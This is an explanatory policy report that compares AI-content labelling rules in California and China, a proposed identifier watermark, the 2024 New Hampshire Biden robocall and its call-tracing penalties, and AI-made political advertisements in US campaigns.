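The last step can identify a business that uses AI to a public authority, but it covers tampering with the system, not misleading content. An agency that used an unmodified generator to deceive donors would not trigger it, and providers have no duty to monitor their licensees.

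TechNet wanted an exemption for sales to businesses because it feared that providers would be liable for content their customers generated without the providers' knowledge. The enacted text has no such exemption, but the fear seems exaggerated. The Act penalizes a provider for failing to add a disclosure, so a provider whose customer generates a false appeal still complies if the appeal carries a proper disclosure.

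The Act doesn't appear to stop the designer from removing the disclosure from a finished file either. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) contains successive versions of that bill. One draft would have banned software and services whose primary purpose was to remove latent disclosures, but the legislature dropped the ban.

### Platforms from January 2027

The platform duties matter more for publishers' names. They begin on 1 January 2027 and apply to any social media platform, file-sharing platform, mass messaging platform or stand-alone search engine with more than two million monthly users. A draft of AB 853 also covered advertising networks, but the final version doesn't. If the agency placed the flood advertisement on news websites through such a network, these duties would probably not apply.

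Under AB 2713, the text of which is available from CalMatters (2026), a platform must detect provenance data and show users clearly:

- whether any is attached to the content
- the name of the AI system or camera that made or substantially altered it
- whether any digital signatures are attached

If the charity had signed the flood advertisement, the donor would learn the generator's name and that the advertisement was signed. The list of required disclosures doesn't include the signer's name, but it isn't exhaustive. The platform must also give enough information to identify the content's "authenticity, origin, or history of modification". A regulator could argue that the origin of an appeal includes the charity behind it, but the platform could easily reply that "or" lets it identify the content's authenticity or history of modification instead.

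Users must also be able to inspect system provenance data. An earlier draft of AB 853 would have let them inspect "any provenance information", which would clearly have covered the charity's name. The platform can now choose to display the data itself, link to a site that does, or offer a download. The download option is the broadest, because it covers "any provenance data" and so would include an identity assertion. It took this form because copyright owners, worried about piracy, had objected to letting users download the content along with its data, according to the analysis of AB 2713 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). The download must now be in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content.

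Platforms need not keep or display personal information, but this exemption doesn't cover an organization's name. Platforms may not knowingly strip system provenance data or digital signatures, as far as is technically feasible. It seems LinkedIn would have to change its practice of removing credentials from the copies it displays. These duties apply only to data that follows widely adopted standards, such as C2PA.

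The charity's signature would probably survive the upload, so a donor who followed a link to a checking site that reads identity assertions could find the charity's name. She might not see it while scrolling.

From 1 January 2027, websites that offer AI systems for download also have a duty not to knowingly offer any that don't add the required disclosures. Cameras and phones first produced for sale in California from 2028 must by default embed a disclosure with the manufacturer's name, the device and the time, but not the photographer's name.

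### Penalties and federal politics

Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a provider that left out the disclosure for 30 days would owe at least $150,000. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue, but Morgan Lewis notes that private individuals can't. A misled donor would therefore have to use another law to recover her money, and the Act gives these officials no claim against the charity for deceiving her.

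SB 1000 also bars anyone from continuing a suit filed before it took effect if the alleged conduct is lawful under the new text. For example, a provider sued in September for failing to offer visible labels could have the case dismissed.

Industry groups opposed SB 942 in 2024 partly because they wanted a federal standard. Federal policy has since moved toward less regulation. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes AI executives meeting President Trump in late September to endorse industry self-regulation, while Governor Gavin Newsom was still considering California's latest bills. That endorsement doesn't override a state statute, though an act of Congress could.

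## China's labelling rules

China required AI services to put their names in generated files eleven months before California did. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other government bodies issued the Labelling Measures in March 2025. The Measures took effect on 1 September 2025 with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* translates the Measures and a set of official answers. In those answers, the regulator says the rules should establish what AI generated, "who generated it" and where it came from. The "who" recorded in the file is the company that runs the AI service.

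### Visible labels

Under the Measures, an "explicit" label is a notice people can see, and an "implicit" label is a hidden marking in the file. The AI service must always add the implicit label, but it must add the explicit one only where the content might confuse the public.

The standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), lists text-to-image services among the typical cases where confusion is possible. If the charity and its agency were in China and used a Chinese generator, the flood picture would therefore normally arrive with words such as "AI生成" ("AI-generated") printed on it. The words must be at an edge or corner and at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side is long, which is 50 pixels on a 1,000 by 1,500 picture. A video must show the label on its opening frame for at least two seconds.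 An audio file can use a spoken notice or the Morse code for "AI", and none of these labels has to name anyone.

The agency would probably want a picture without a visible label, which the Measures allow it to request. The AI company may provide one if its user agreement makes the agency responsible for labelling, but the company must then keep logs, including who received the picture, for at least six months. The hidden metadata must stay in the file. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026), an analysis from the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes how ByteDance's Dreamina has turned this exception into a paid feature by adding visible watermarks for free users but not for subscribers.

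Anyone who then publishes the content on a platform must declare that AI generated it and use the platform's labelling tool. Unlike the EU's rules, the Measures do not exempt personal use, so a supporter who posted her own AI-generated flood scene would have to declare it, just as the agency would.

### The seven metadata fields

The hidden metadata is a line of text with the keyword "AIGC" (AI-generated content) and seven fields. The table shows these fields for the flood advertisement, with invented names and numbers for the AI service (RiverImage) and the platform (PlazaVideo).

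| Field | What it holds | When the generator makes the picture | After the platform publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 for AI-generated, 2 for possibly, 3 for suspected | 1 | 1 |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the AI service | RiverImage | RiverImage |
| ProduceID | The AI service's unique number for the content | RI-20261014-0073 | RI-20261014-0073 |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from the AI service | A signature, or nothing | A signature, or nothing |
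| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform | RiverImage | PlazaVideo |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the content | RI-20261014-0073 | PV-88120456 |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the platform | Nothing | A signature, or nothing |

The standard defines the value of "ContentProducer" as the name or code of the generation service provider, meaning an organization or individual that uses AI to offer generation services to the public. The value therefore identifies neither the agency that made the advertisement nor the charity that ordered it. The agency is the provider's customer, though it could become a "producer" by launching an image generator of its own.

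"ContentPropagator" means the service that distributes the content, which is the social platform, so it doesn't identify the publisher either. Before the upload there is no platform to name, so under the standard, the AI service enters its own name and number a second time. California's rules also require the provider's name, but not the platform's.

A company can use the two reserved fields to protect the metadata against tampering. In a C2PA manifest, a signature and a hash tie the record to one picture. The Chinese standard requires neither a signature nor a hash, so a fraudster could copy the line from one file into another, or type in the name of an AI company that had nothing to do with the picture. The Measures forbid malicious forgery, but the basic format does little to prevent it. The standard's example of a digital signature is only 40 hexadecimal digits long, which is the length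 of a SHA-1 hash and shorter than signatures in common use. If it is just a hash, anyone who altered the metadata could compute a new one.

A file may hold only one of these records. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates a February 2026 article by Yu Yonghe, who runs the CAC bureau responsible for technical rules. Yu explains that recording every platform along the way would make tracing more effective but would cost the platforms too much, so the metadata keeps only the last one. If somebody saved the flood advertisement from PlazaVideo and posted it on a second platform, the second platform's name and number would replace PlazaVideo's. An investigator who started from that copy would find the reposter's account and would have to find the original post some other way.

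### What the platform checks and displays

When the agency uploads the advertisement, the platform looks for the hidden metadata. What it must tell viewers depends on what it finds:

- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform's notice must state this as a fact.
- If there is no such metadata but the uploader declares the use of AI, the notice must state that the content may be AI-generated.
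- If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice must describe the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

In all three cases, the platform puts the notice next to the content and adds a content number and its own name or code to the metadata. The notice doesn't have to name the charity, the agency or the AI company.

Under the middle category, viewers can learn only that AI "may" have made a picture, even when the agency knows that it did. This would happen if the designer added the logo in a program that drops the metadata and the agency then declared that AI made the picture.

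Sources differ on whether platforms have to search for unlabelled content. Qian describes active detection as a duty. Yu writes that detection is not mandatory and that the system relies on users' declarations and any traces platforms identify. Yu's account fits the wording of the Measures better, because the third category applies only once a platform has detected something.

### From a content number to a person

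An official trying to find out who was behind the flood advertisement could start with the AI company's name and the content number. The company could look up the number in its logs and find the account that generated the picture. It should also know who holds the account, because providers must verify users' real identities before offering them the service, according to DLA Piper's legal guide *Artificial Intelligence in China*. They can use a mobile phone number, an identity card number, the national online identity service or a unified social credit code, which is an organization's registration number. If the agency had registered with its code, the official would have its legal identity and could ask it who its client was.

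The platform's content number offers a second route, through the account that uploaded the advertisement, and is more useful for finding a publisher. If the charity had posted the appeal from its own account, the platform's records would lead to the charity, while the AI company's records would still lead to the agency.

Both routes depend on the logs. The Measures set a retention period for logs only when a user receives content without a visible label, though Qian reads the wider framework as requiring logs of everything a provider generates. The Measures also direct service providers to share labelling information to help the authorities fight crime.

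Chinese police could already find people who misused AI before the labelling rules took effect. On 10 March 2025, a person named Xu used an app's AI feature to write a false story about a top celebrity losing a fortune at gambling, and spread it on several platforms. Geopolitechs reports that the Ministry of Public Security published the results of its investigation four days later, and that Xu received eight days of administrative detention. The new metadata might make such investigations easier, but the police evidently did not need it to find Xu.

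The state can trace who published something without readers ever finding out. A donor can't ask the AI company for the agency's registration details, and the authorities don't always reveal whom they have caught. In November 2026, the CAC announced that platforms had acted against 3,961 accounts in a campaign against AI impersonation of public figures. The notice, in Xinhua's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026), gives examples of accounts that faked celebrities' faces and voices to sell goods, but replaces part of each account name with asterisks. Customers who bought from one of these accounts might not recognize it in the list.

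Courts can hold a publisher responsible more directly. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) describes a March 2026 case in Beijing against a user who made AI videos of a dead livestreaming host, falsely claiming that the host had relied on pills and alcohol to work. The host's agency sued, and the court ordered the user to apologize and pay compensation, noting that the user had neither labelled the videos nor cited sources. The presiding judge, Wu Jiao, said that people can't use AI generation as an excuse to avoid responsibility for what they publish. The missing label counted against the user, but the harm to the agency's reputation came from the false claims.

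Businesses face a similar rule for AI customer service. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026) reports on a national standard under which a company can't refuse to honour its AI's promises by arguing that the AI's answers don't represent the company's position.

The earlier privacy objection to public naming was that a witness might need protection from a hostile government. China's system hides her name from readers, but the government can still get it. This is about the worst arrangement for her, and it does little for a misled donor.

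### A proposal to hide the user's identifier in the picture

The metadata required by China's rules can be traced to a person only through a company's records, and a screenshot removes it. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms*, an April 2026 proposal by researchers mostly at US universities, would instead hide in the pixels an identifier derived from the user.

The generator turns the user's identifier into a short message $P$ and signs it with a private key, producing a 1,024-bit signature $S$. Three of the methods the researchers compare hide the whole signature in a picture by making tiny changes to its pixel values or frequency components. Two "spread-spectrum" methods hide only a 32-bit fingerprint, computed from a hash of $S$, as faint noise across the picture. The decoder then measures how closely the noise matches an expected fingerprint.

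Decoding is supposed to happen only after a separate AI classifier has judged the picture and its text to be harmful in combination. In the paper's example, a harmless street scene becomes a threat when someone posts it with the words "I know your address". The classifier reached nearly 95% validation accuracy on an existing set of image and text pairs, which was used in place of AI-generated posts.

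The two spread-spectrum methods worked best after heavy JPEG compression, succeeding on 96.8% and 77.4% of 1,100 images, while the three methods that store the full signature failed on every image. The results for blurring and resizing are less reliable. According to the text, blurring destroyed all three full-signature methods, but in the results table one of them survived it in every image. The same method also survived resizing every time in the table, which is hard to believe because it stores data in the lowest bits of the pixel values, and resizing recalculates those values.

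The short fingerprint creates a risk of accusing the wrong person. After blurring, one spread-spectrum method read between 3.1% and 21.9% of the bits incorrectly, which is between one and seven bits out of 32. If investigators accepted up to seven wrong bits, the probability that an unrelated user's fingerprint would match by chance is

$$\frac{1}{2^{32}}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{32}{k} \approx 0.00105$$

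or about 1 in 950. If they compared the picture with the fingerprints of a million users, they should expect roughly a thousand false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce this number but miss more genuine matches. A longer fingerprint would help too, though it would be harder to hide.

Even a perfect match identifies only the person who generated the picture, and somebody else could have saved the street scene and added the threat. After a match, the researchers would link the identifier to accounts on other platforms, using evidence such as usernames, activity patterns and, with authorization, browser cookies. A mistake would do the most damage at this step, which they did not test.

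The proposal would also put an identifier in every picture, including harmless ones. The decoder works on any marked picture, so the classifier is a safeguard only if investigators choose to follow it. In this respect the proposal is more intrusive than the Labelling Measures, which encourage watermarks but don't require them and call for a number identifying the content rather than the user.

### Compliance and enforcement

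In the first four months, by Yu's count, the main Chinese AI services labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and the main platforms put notices on more than 220 million. People never post most of what they generate, such as chatbot answers, so the difference isn't in itself evidence of evasion. The secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee, which also issued guidance for the labelling system, ran a survey one month after the rules took effect. Of the respondents, 76.4% had noticed more labels and 60% found them helpful.

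The first large enforcement action came in February 2026. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) reports that the regulator had platforms remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 pieces of content for missing labels. *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (OECD, 2026), a May entry in the OECD's incident monitor, gives a much higher number of accounts, 98,000.

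In April the CAC acted against companies for labelling violations. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) names the video editor Jianying, the app Cat Box and the image generator Jimeng AI (Dreamina's Chinese name). The measures included warnings and orders to correct the violations. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that regulators also penalized the individuals responsible.

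A wider campaign against AI misuse began the same month. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) reports that the campaign's first phase removed more than 6 million items, penalized 26,000 accounts and dealt with 14,000 AI products, including websites and apps. By 2 September, the second phase had removed another 5.61 million items and penalized 49,000 accounts. These totals also cover violent and vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children, so they are a poor measure of how many people obey the labelling rules.

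In early June, Qian still found many obviously AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and on Rednote, a social platform that receives over 9 million posts a day. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove watermarks. Commercial detectors recognized 91% of fully generated pictures but only 55% of real pictures that AI had partly changed. Platforms also flag human work as AI-generated, and some artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove that they don't use AI. Qian thinks regulators should aim for a tolerable level of deception, because perfect detection is probably impossible.

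A label may not be enough even when it is there. *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？* ("Why does an 'AI-generated' label still fail to stop false information?"), published by Workers' Daily in 2026, describes a case much like the flood appeal. Several boys, all called Xiaohai, appeared on short-video platforms and wept about growing up in poverty with a single parent. Many older viewers bought goods from them to help, and some travelled alone by train to visit. All the boys were AI-generated, and the money presumably went to whoever ran the accounts.

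## The 2024 New Hampshire robocall

Investigators can use company records to find a publisher even when everything the audience sees and hears is false. On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received a recorded call in a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's. The voice called Republican efforts to draw Democrats into their primary "a bunch of malarkey" and told voters to save their vote for November. Biden hadn't recorded the message, and voting in the primary would not have stopped anyone from voting in November. The number on voters' screens belonged to a woman who knew nothing about the call.

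### Who made the call

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone services in the United States. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the operation from emails, text messages, subpoenas and an interview with Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind it. Kramer, who says he has worked on campaigns in 38 states, planned the call and wrote the script. He included "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's signature catchphrase.

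At 8:57 on Saturday morning, Kramer emailed the script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician whom the FCC does not name. The magician made the recording with software from the website of Eleven Labs, a voice-cloning company, and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 on Kramer's behalf.

Kramer had already asked Voice Broadcasting, a firm that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to prepare for a Sunday night campaign. He gave the firm the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters and the number to display on caller ID. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Life passed the calls to carriers that put them on the public telephone network. One carrier, Lingo Telecom, handled 3,978 of the 9,581 calls. The last call went out at 7:12 p.m., about an hour after the first.

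Kramer had the calls display a local number because people are more likely to answer one. The FCC removed the owner's name from its published orders, but the League of Women Voters, a voting-rights organization that later sued Kramer, identifies her as Kathy Sullivan. According to CyberScoop, she was a former state Democratic Party official running a write-in campaign for Biden, who had not put his name on the ballot. Kramer found her number in the campaign's federal filings.

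With his permission, Voice Broadcasting added a closing line telling voters to call the same number if they wanted no more calls. By about eight o'clock, Sullivan had received eleven calls. She spent that night and the next day correcting the false information.

In the terms used for the flood advertisement, Eleven Labs was the provider and the magician operated its tool. Kramer was the closest to a publisher because he decided to send the message, although he sent it in other people's names. The campaign of Dean Phillips, one of Biden's opponents, had hired him to work in two other states, but he told investigators that he had made the calls on nobody else's behalf. A voter who wanted to complain about the call had only Biden's voice and Sullivan's number to go on, and neither identified Kramer.

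### Tracing the people and identifying the tool

Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the call because he had *spoofed* the number, meaning that he had made phones display a false one. This was a mistake. Spoofing changes what the recipient sees, but each company that handles a call still knows which customer or company sent it. Investigators could therefore work backwards:

1. The Industry Traceback Group, the telephone industry's official call-tracing body, identified Lingo as the first carrier for some of the calls.
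2. Lingo identified Life as the customer that had sent them.
3. Life identified Voice Broadcasting as the user of its equipment, and Kramer as Voice Broadcasting's client.
4. Messages from Life, Kramer and the magician showed who had written the script, made the recording and chosen the number.

Life's response to the FCC's subpoena is dated 7 February, 17 days after the calls. The magician told his story to NBC News on 23 February, and Kramer publicly took responsibility three days later. Investigators therefore seem to have had Kramer's name about two weeks before the public did.

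Pindrop, a voice-security company, analysed the recording and concluded that Eleven Labs' text-to-speech software had produced it. NBC News then reported that the magician had used Eleven Labs. The FCC cites both in one footnote. Neither finding was needed to identify Kramer, and Eleven Labs' own records would presumably have led first to the magician.

The call tracing led to penalties. The FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, said the actions against Kramer and Lingo completed the agency's investigation. The League sued Kramer, Lingo, Life, and Voice Broadcasting. Neither Eleven Labs nor the magician was a party to any of these proceedings, and there is no public sign that Eleven Labs has paid a penalty over the call. The magician gave a sworn statement in the League's suit, and Kramer said the magician hadn't known how the recording would be used.

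### The cases against Kramer

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under the Truth in Caller ID Act. The act bans knowingly causing misleading caller information to appear with the intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. According to the FCC, a violation doesn't depend on the call's content. Legally, the fine was for using Sullivan's number, but the imitation of Biden helped prove Kramer's intent and made the conduct more serious.

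FCC staff checked a sample of 3,000 calls. The usual amount was $1,000 a call, which the FCC doubled because Kramer had acted intentionally and egregiously and had caused substantial harm:

$$3{,}000 \times \$1{,}000 \times 2 = \$6{,}000{,}000$$

Kramer confirmed by email that he had received the proposed fine, but didn't contest it. Ramer (2025) reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that Kramer told the Associated Press he would not pay. The FCC can refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department for collection. As of December 2026, there was no public sign that the government had collected any of the fine.

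New Hampshire also prosecuted him on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted organizing the call, but a jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025. According to Ramer, he argued that the state's voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary was only a straw poll that the national party hadn't approved. His lawyers also argued that he hadn't impersonated a candidate, since the recording never mentioned Biden's name and Biden wasn't a declared candidate in the primary.

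The verdict doesn't show which arguments persuaded the jury. The argument about Biden's name raises a problem for any law that depends on names, because listeners can recognize a famous voice even when the speaker isn't named.

Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI and had thought of the call as his "one good deed this year". This is hard to reconcile with his behaviour at the time. The morning after the calls, he sent the magician a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh", and the magician later said he had been asked to delete their emails.

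The League and three voters who had received the call filed their civil suit in March 2024. Kramer never appeared in court, so the court treated their factual allegations as conceded. In October 2025, a magistrate judge recommended holding him liable on all four claims, under the Voting Rights Act, the federal law on automated calls and two New Hampshire election laws. One of the state laws requires recorded political messages to identify who is behind them and who paid. The *Report and Recommendation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) explains that his acquittal didn't prevent this, because the civil claims rested on different laws and required less proof.

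The magistrate judge recommended $7,500 for each voter, triple the $2,500 the laws provided, because Kramer had acted knowingly. All three voters had realized that the call was fake and had voted anyway. Later in 2025, according to the League of Women Voters, the court entered judgment on all four claims, awarded the voters damages and permanently banned Kramer from running similar campaigns. The voters may have difficulty collecting, since Kramer ignored the suit.

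The League calls the ruling a critical precedent, which seems too strong for a judgment against an absent defendant. Courts disagree about whether private parties can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act, and the magistrate judge assumed they could without deciding the question. The reasoning about automated calls is more useful for deciding who is accountable. Kramer hadn't dialled any numbers himself, but the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire treated the calling companies as his agents and recommended holding him liable for what they did.

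### How carriers sign calls

A false number should have made the calls look suspicious. FCC rules have required carriers, with some exceptions, to sign calls on their internet-based networks since 30 June 2021. The system is called STIR/SHAKEN, a contrived abbreviation of "Secure Telephone Identity Revisited" and "Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs". It uses the same kind of keys and certificates as a Content Credential, but the signed information concerns a phone call:

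1. The first carrier decides how much it knows about the caller's right to use the displayed number, and chooses an *attestation level*.
2. It signs the caller information and the level with its private key, and attaches the result to the data that sets up the call.
3. The signed data travels with the call through any other carriers.
4. The recipient's carrier checks the signature and certificate. It can then use the attestation level, together with other information, when it decides whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious.

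The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), which proposed a fine for Lingo, sets out the three levels. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Level | What the carrier attests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A, full | It put the call on the network, can identify its customer and has verified the customer's association with the number | A business calls from a number that the carrier assigned to it |
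| B, partial | It put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the association with the number | A known business calls from another carrier's number, which nobody has checked |
| C, gateway | It has no relationship with whoever started the call | A call arrives from a foreign network |

These levels describe what the signer knows about its customer and the number, while C2PA's assurance levels rate products. A carrier that knows less can still sign a call honestly by using a lower level.

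Even a correct A attestation doesn't necessarily identify the caller. The certificate identifies the carrier, and the "customer" is whoever buys service from that carrier. Lingo's customer was Life, and Voice Broadcasting and Kramer were further back in the chain. The attestation also doesn't cover what the caller says. If Kramer had displayed a number that belonged to him, a carrier could have given the fake Biden call an A after careful checks.

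### How a false number got an A

Lingo signed all 3,978 of its calls at level A. Its policy was to sign calls from numbers it had not issued at level A if the customer certified that it would identify its own clients and had a verified association with the number. Life had certified this on a one-page tick-box form dated 2 July 2021, two days after the deadline for signing calls. Lingo was still relying on that form two and a half years later, although it covered Life's calls in general and wasn't specific to Sullivan's number.

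Lingo's explanations changed during the investigation. In February 2024 it told the FCC that its equipment had "inadvertently" signed the calls at level A. In March it said that it had verified the number's ownership through its contract with Life. The FCC couldn't tell which explanation was accurate. In May, Lingo reported that it had signed 13,235 calls from Life at level A, apparently all showing Sullivan's number, although Life had counted only 9,581 calls. The FCC had no time to check the new figure. It based the proposed fine on 2,000 calls that its staff had verified, at $1,000 each.

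The main legal dispute was over how much a carrier must check before giving a call an A-level attestation. The industry standard requires the carrier to have "established a verified association" with the number. One way to do this is to determine, for example through a business agreement, that the customer may use the number. The FCC decided that a "generic, blanket, check-the-box" agreement was not enough, because it gave Lingo no evidence about the specific number used.

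Commissioner Nathan Simington voted for the proposed fine but thought Lingo had probably complied with industry standards. He objected that the FCC had never required more than that and was creating a vague new rule through a penalty. Commissioner Brendan Carr raised a similar concern about the FCC using enforcement to make rules.

The FCC's reading of the standard seems better, since a customer's general promise doesn't verify anything about a particular number. Lingo could suitably have used level B instead, because it had dealt with Life for 16 years but had not checked the number. Simington was right, though, that other carriers could not tell from the decision how much checking would protect them from a fine.

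The size of the A-level attestation's effect is uncertain. The FCC says it made other carriers less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious, but does not estimate how many fewer voters would have received the calls with a lower level. If Life's count is right, other carriers put the remaining 5,603 calls on the network, so more care at Lingo alone would not have stopped the whole campaign.

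The signatures still had some use. According to the FCC, one purpose of STIR/SHAKEN is to help investigators trace suspicious calls. Lingo's signature was false about the caller's right to use the number, but it correctly identified Lingo, which gave investigators a good place to start.

### What the companies agreed to

Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million, half the proposed fine. The FCC's *Order* (2024) divides the money into four instalments, the last due in August 2025. Lingo admitted only the facts about how it had signed the calls. The League dropped its claims against the company in March 2025.

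Under the settlement, Lingo may give a call an A-level attestation only when it supplied the displayed number to the calling party. This is stricter than the industry standard and much easier to apply. Lingo must also check the identity of customers who buy the kind of connection that Life used. A business must supply documents showing its legal name and address, and Lingo must confirm that the person placing the order is authorised to act for the business. (IPTC asks for similar checks before it accepts a publisher's certificate.) Lingo can't take cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency for calls. The three-year compliance programme runs until August 2027 and binds only Lingo.

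Life and Voice Broadcasting settled with the League in May 2025. The *Consent Judgment* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire awards no damages, and each side paid its own costs. The two companies must now obtain a signed attestation for each number a client wants to display, and check that the client using the number is the one that signed for it. A staff member must also listen to the recording before any calls go out.

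Kramer could have signed a false attestation for Sullivan's number, so the paperwork alone might not have stopped him. But he would have had to lie in writing under his own client account, and an employee would have had to listen to a recording in which an imitation of the president's voice told Democrats not to vote. These checks are also closer to the source than Lingo's, because Voice Broadcasting dealt with Kramer directly.

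The same weakness could appear in signed names on images. A software company might sign identity assertions for its customers and let them confirm, by ticking a box, that they represent the organizations they name. A fraudster could then tick the box for the flood charity. The signature would verify, and a donor's app might show the charity's name as confirmed, although nobody had contacted the charity. IPTC's rule against shared vendor certificates guards against part of this problem, but only on IPTC's own list.

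An identity attestation is only as reliable as the signer's checks, and the signer needs a reason to make them. Lingo's customers paid it to carry calls, and an A attestation helped those calls get through, while a wrong A harmed voters and Sullivan. Similarly, an applicant pays a certificate authority's fee, but much of the harm from certifying an impostor falls on the public. That mistake can seriously threaten the authority's business if the people who run a trust list notice it and remove the authority.

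The FCC went further and made Lingo pay for signing calls carelessly. The settlement comes to about $250 for each of the 3,978 calls, probably far more than Lingo would have spent finding out whose number they displayed.

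## AI-made political advertisements

American party committees and super PACs usually put their names on the AI-made advertisements they publish, unlike the man behind the New Hampshire robocall, who hid his identity. (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate.) Campaign law often requires the name, whether or not the pictures were made with AI. Whether the advertisement also needs an AI label depends mostly on the state.

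### A deepfake of Senator Schumer

On 17 October 2025, during a US government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) posted a 30-second video on X and YouTube. In it, an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, grins and repeats "Every day gets better for us". According to the NPR report *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (WUFT, 2025), Schumer really had said this to Punchbowl News, which published the quote only as text. He then explained that the Democrats had prepared for a fight over health care. The video leaves out this explanation and ends with a narrator claiming that Democrats love what the shutdown is doing to the country.

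The video had a small, transparent watermark in the bottom right corner with the NRSC's logo and the words "AI GENERATED". YouTube also labelled it "Altered or synthetic content". Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, did not think the watermark clearly informed people scrolling through their feeds that the video was AI-generated.

The NRSC's responsibility for the video was clear without an investigation. Its logo was on the video, its accounts had posted it, and its communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, defended it to reporters. The NRSC disclosed in its press release that it had used "artificial intelligence software" but didn't name the software. The public therefore knew who published the video but not which AI company was involved, whereas a donor who read the flood picture's manifest would learn the AI company but not the publisher.

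The logo may have mattered more here than any "paid for by" notice. Federal law requires that notice on internet advertising when someone pays to place it on another person's or group's website or app, so the NRSC would generally not need one for a free post on its own accounts.

The AI label was accurate, but it didn't resolve the main complaint. Rodriguez said that these were "Chuck Schumer's own words". Farid replied that the NRSC could have shown the quotation over a picture of Schumer, as campaigns often do, and that inventing footage of him was different. A larger label would have made it more obvious that the footage was invented, but viewers still wouldn't have known what Schumer had been talking about.

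Federal regulators had little to enforce. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) had decided in 2024 that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies to AI as it does to any other technology. But the main part of that ban concerns candidates and their agents who falsely claim to speak for an opponent, and the NRSC doesn't do that when it puts its own logo on a video. The FEC was also short of commissioners, which Piper, in *FEC DISPUTE*, thought made it unlikely to resolve a group's 2026 complaint about a Michigan candidate's unreported Facebook advertising.

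### Labels and sponsors in the 2026 midterms

The NRSC used the same method in March 2026 against James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an AI-generated Talarico beaming in front of a Texas flag while he reads out his old social media posts. The posts were real, but the pleased remarks between them, such as "Oh, I love this one too!", were fabricated. A CNN fact-check carried by KEYT found no evidence that Talarico made them.

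The words "AI GENERATED" stayed on the screen for almost the whole video, but they were small, mostly faint and in a bottom corner. The NRSC again announced the advertisement in its own name, and said it had used AI to show Talarico "reading his own words". A viewer who noticed the label would know that the footage was artificial, but could not tell the real posts from the invented comments.

A Michigan advertisement against the congressional candidate Bridget Brink had a clear sponsor notice, but whether it used AI was disputed. According to Michigan Advance, the notice named Michigan Values PAC as the payer and said that no candidate had authorized the advertisement. A complaint to the state's Bureau of Elections alleged that the group had used AI to make Donald Trump appear to hold a portfolio with Brink's picture on it. Viewers who watched as far as the notice could identify the group,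 but the news site had to use two detection tools to check whether the group had used AI.

*The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) compares several advertisements from other sponsors, some of which disclosed more about AI and some of which disclosed nothing. Front Line Action, a super PAC, showed the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed in an invented family photograph and playing a board game with cards such as "Death to America". Written and spoken notices disclosed the use of AI. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, ran deepfakes of Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia having beauty treatments. These had no AI notice, and Georgia law didn't require one.

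The Senate Leadership Fund's choice was the more common one. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published three counts during 2026:

| Count | AI-made advertisements | Estimated spending | Share with an AI notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| To 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | Under 30% |

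Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* gives the May figures, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives the September ones. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) gives the October total and reports that the project found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 81% of the advertisements in the October count.

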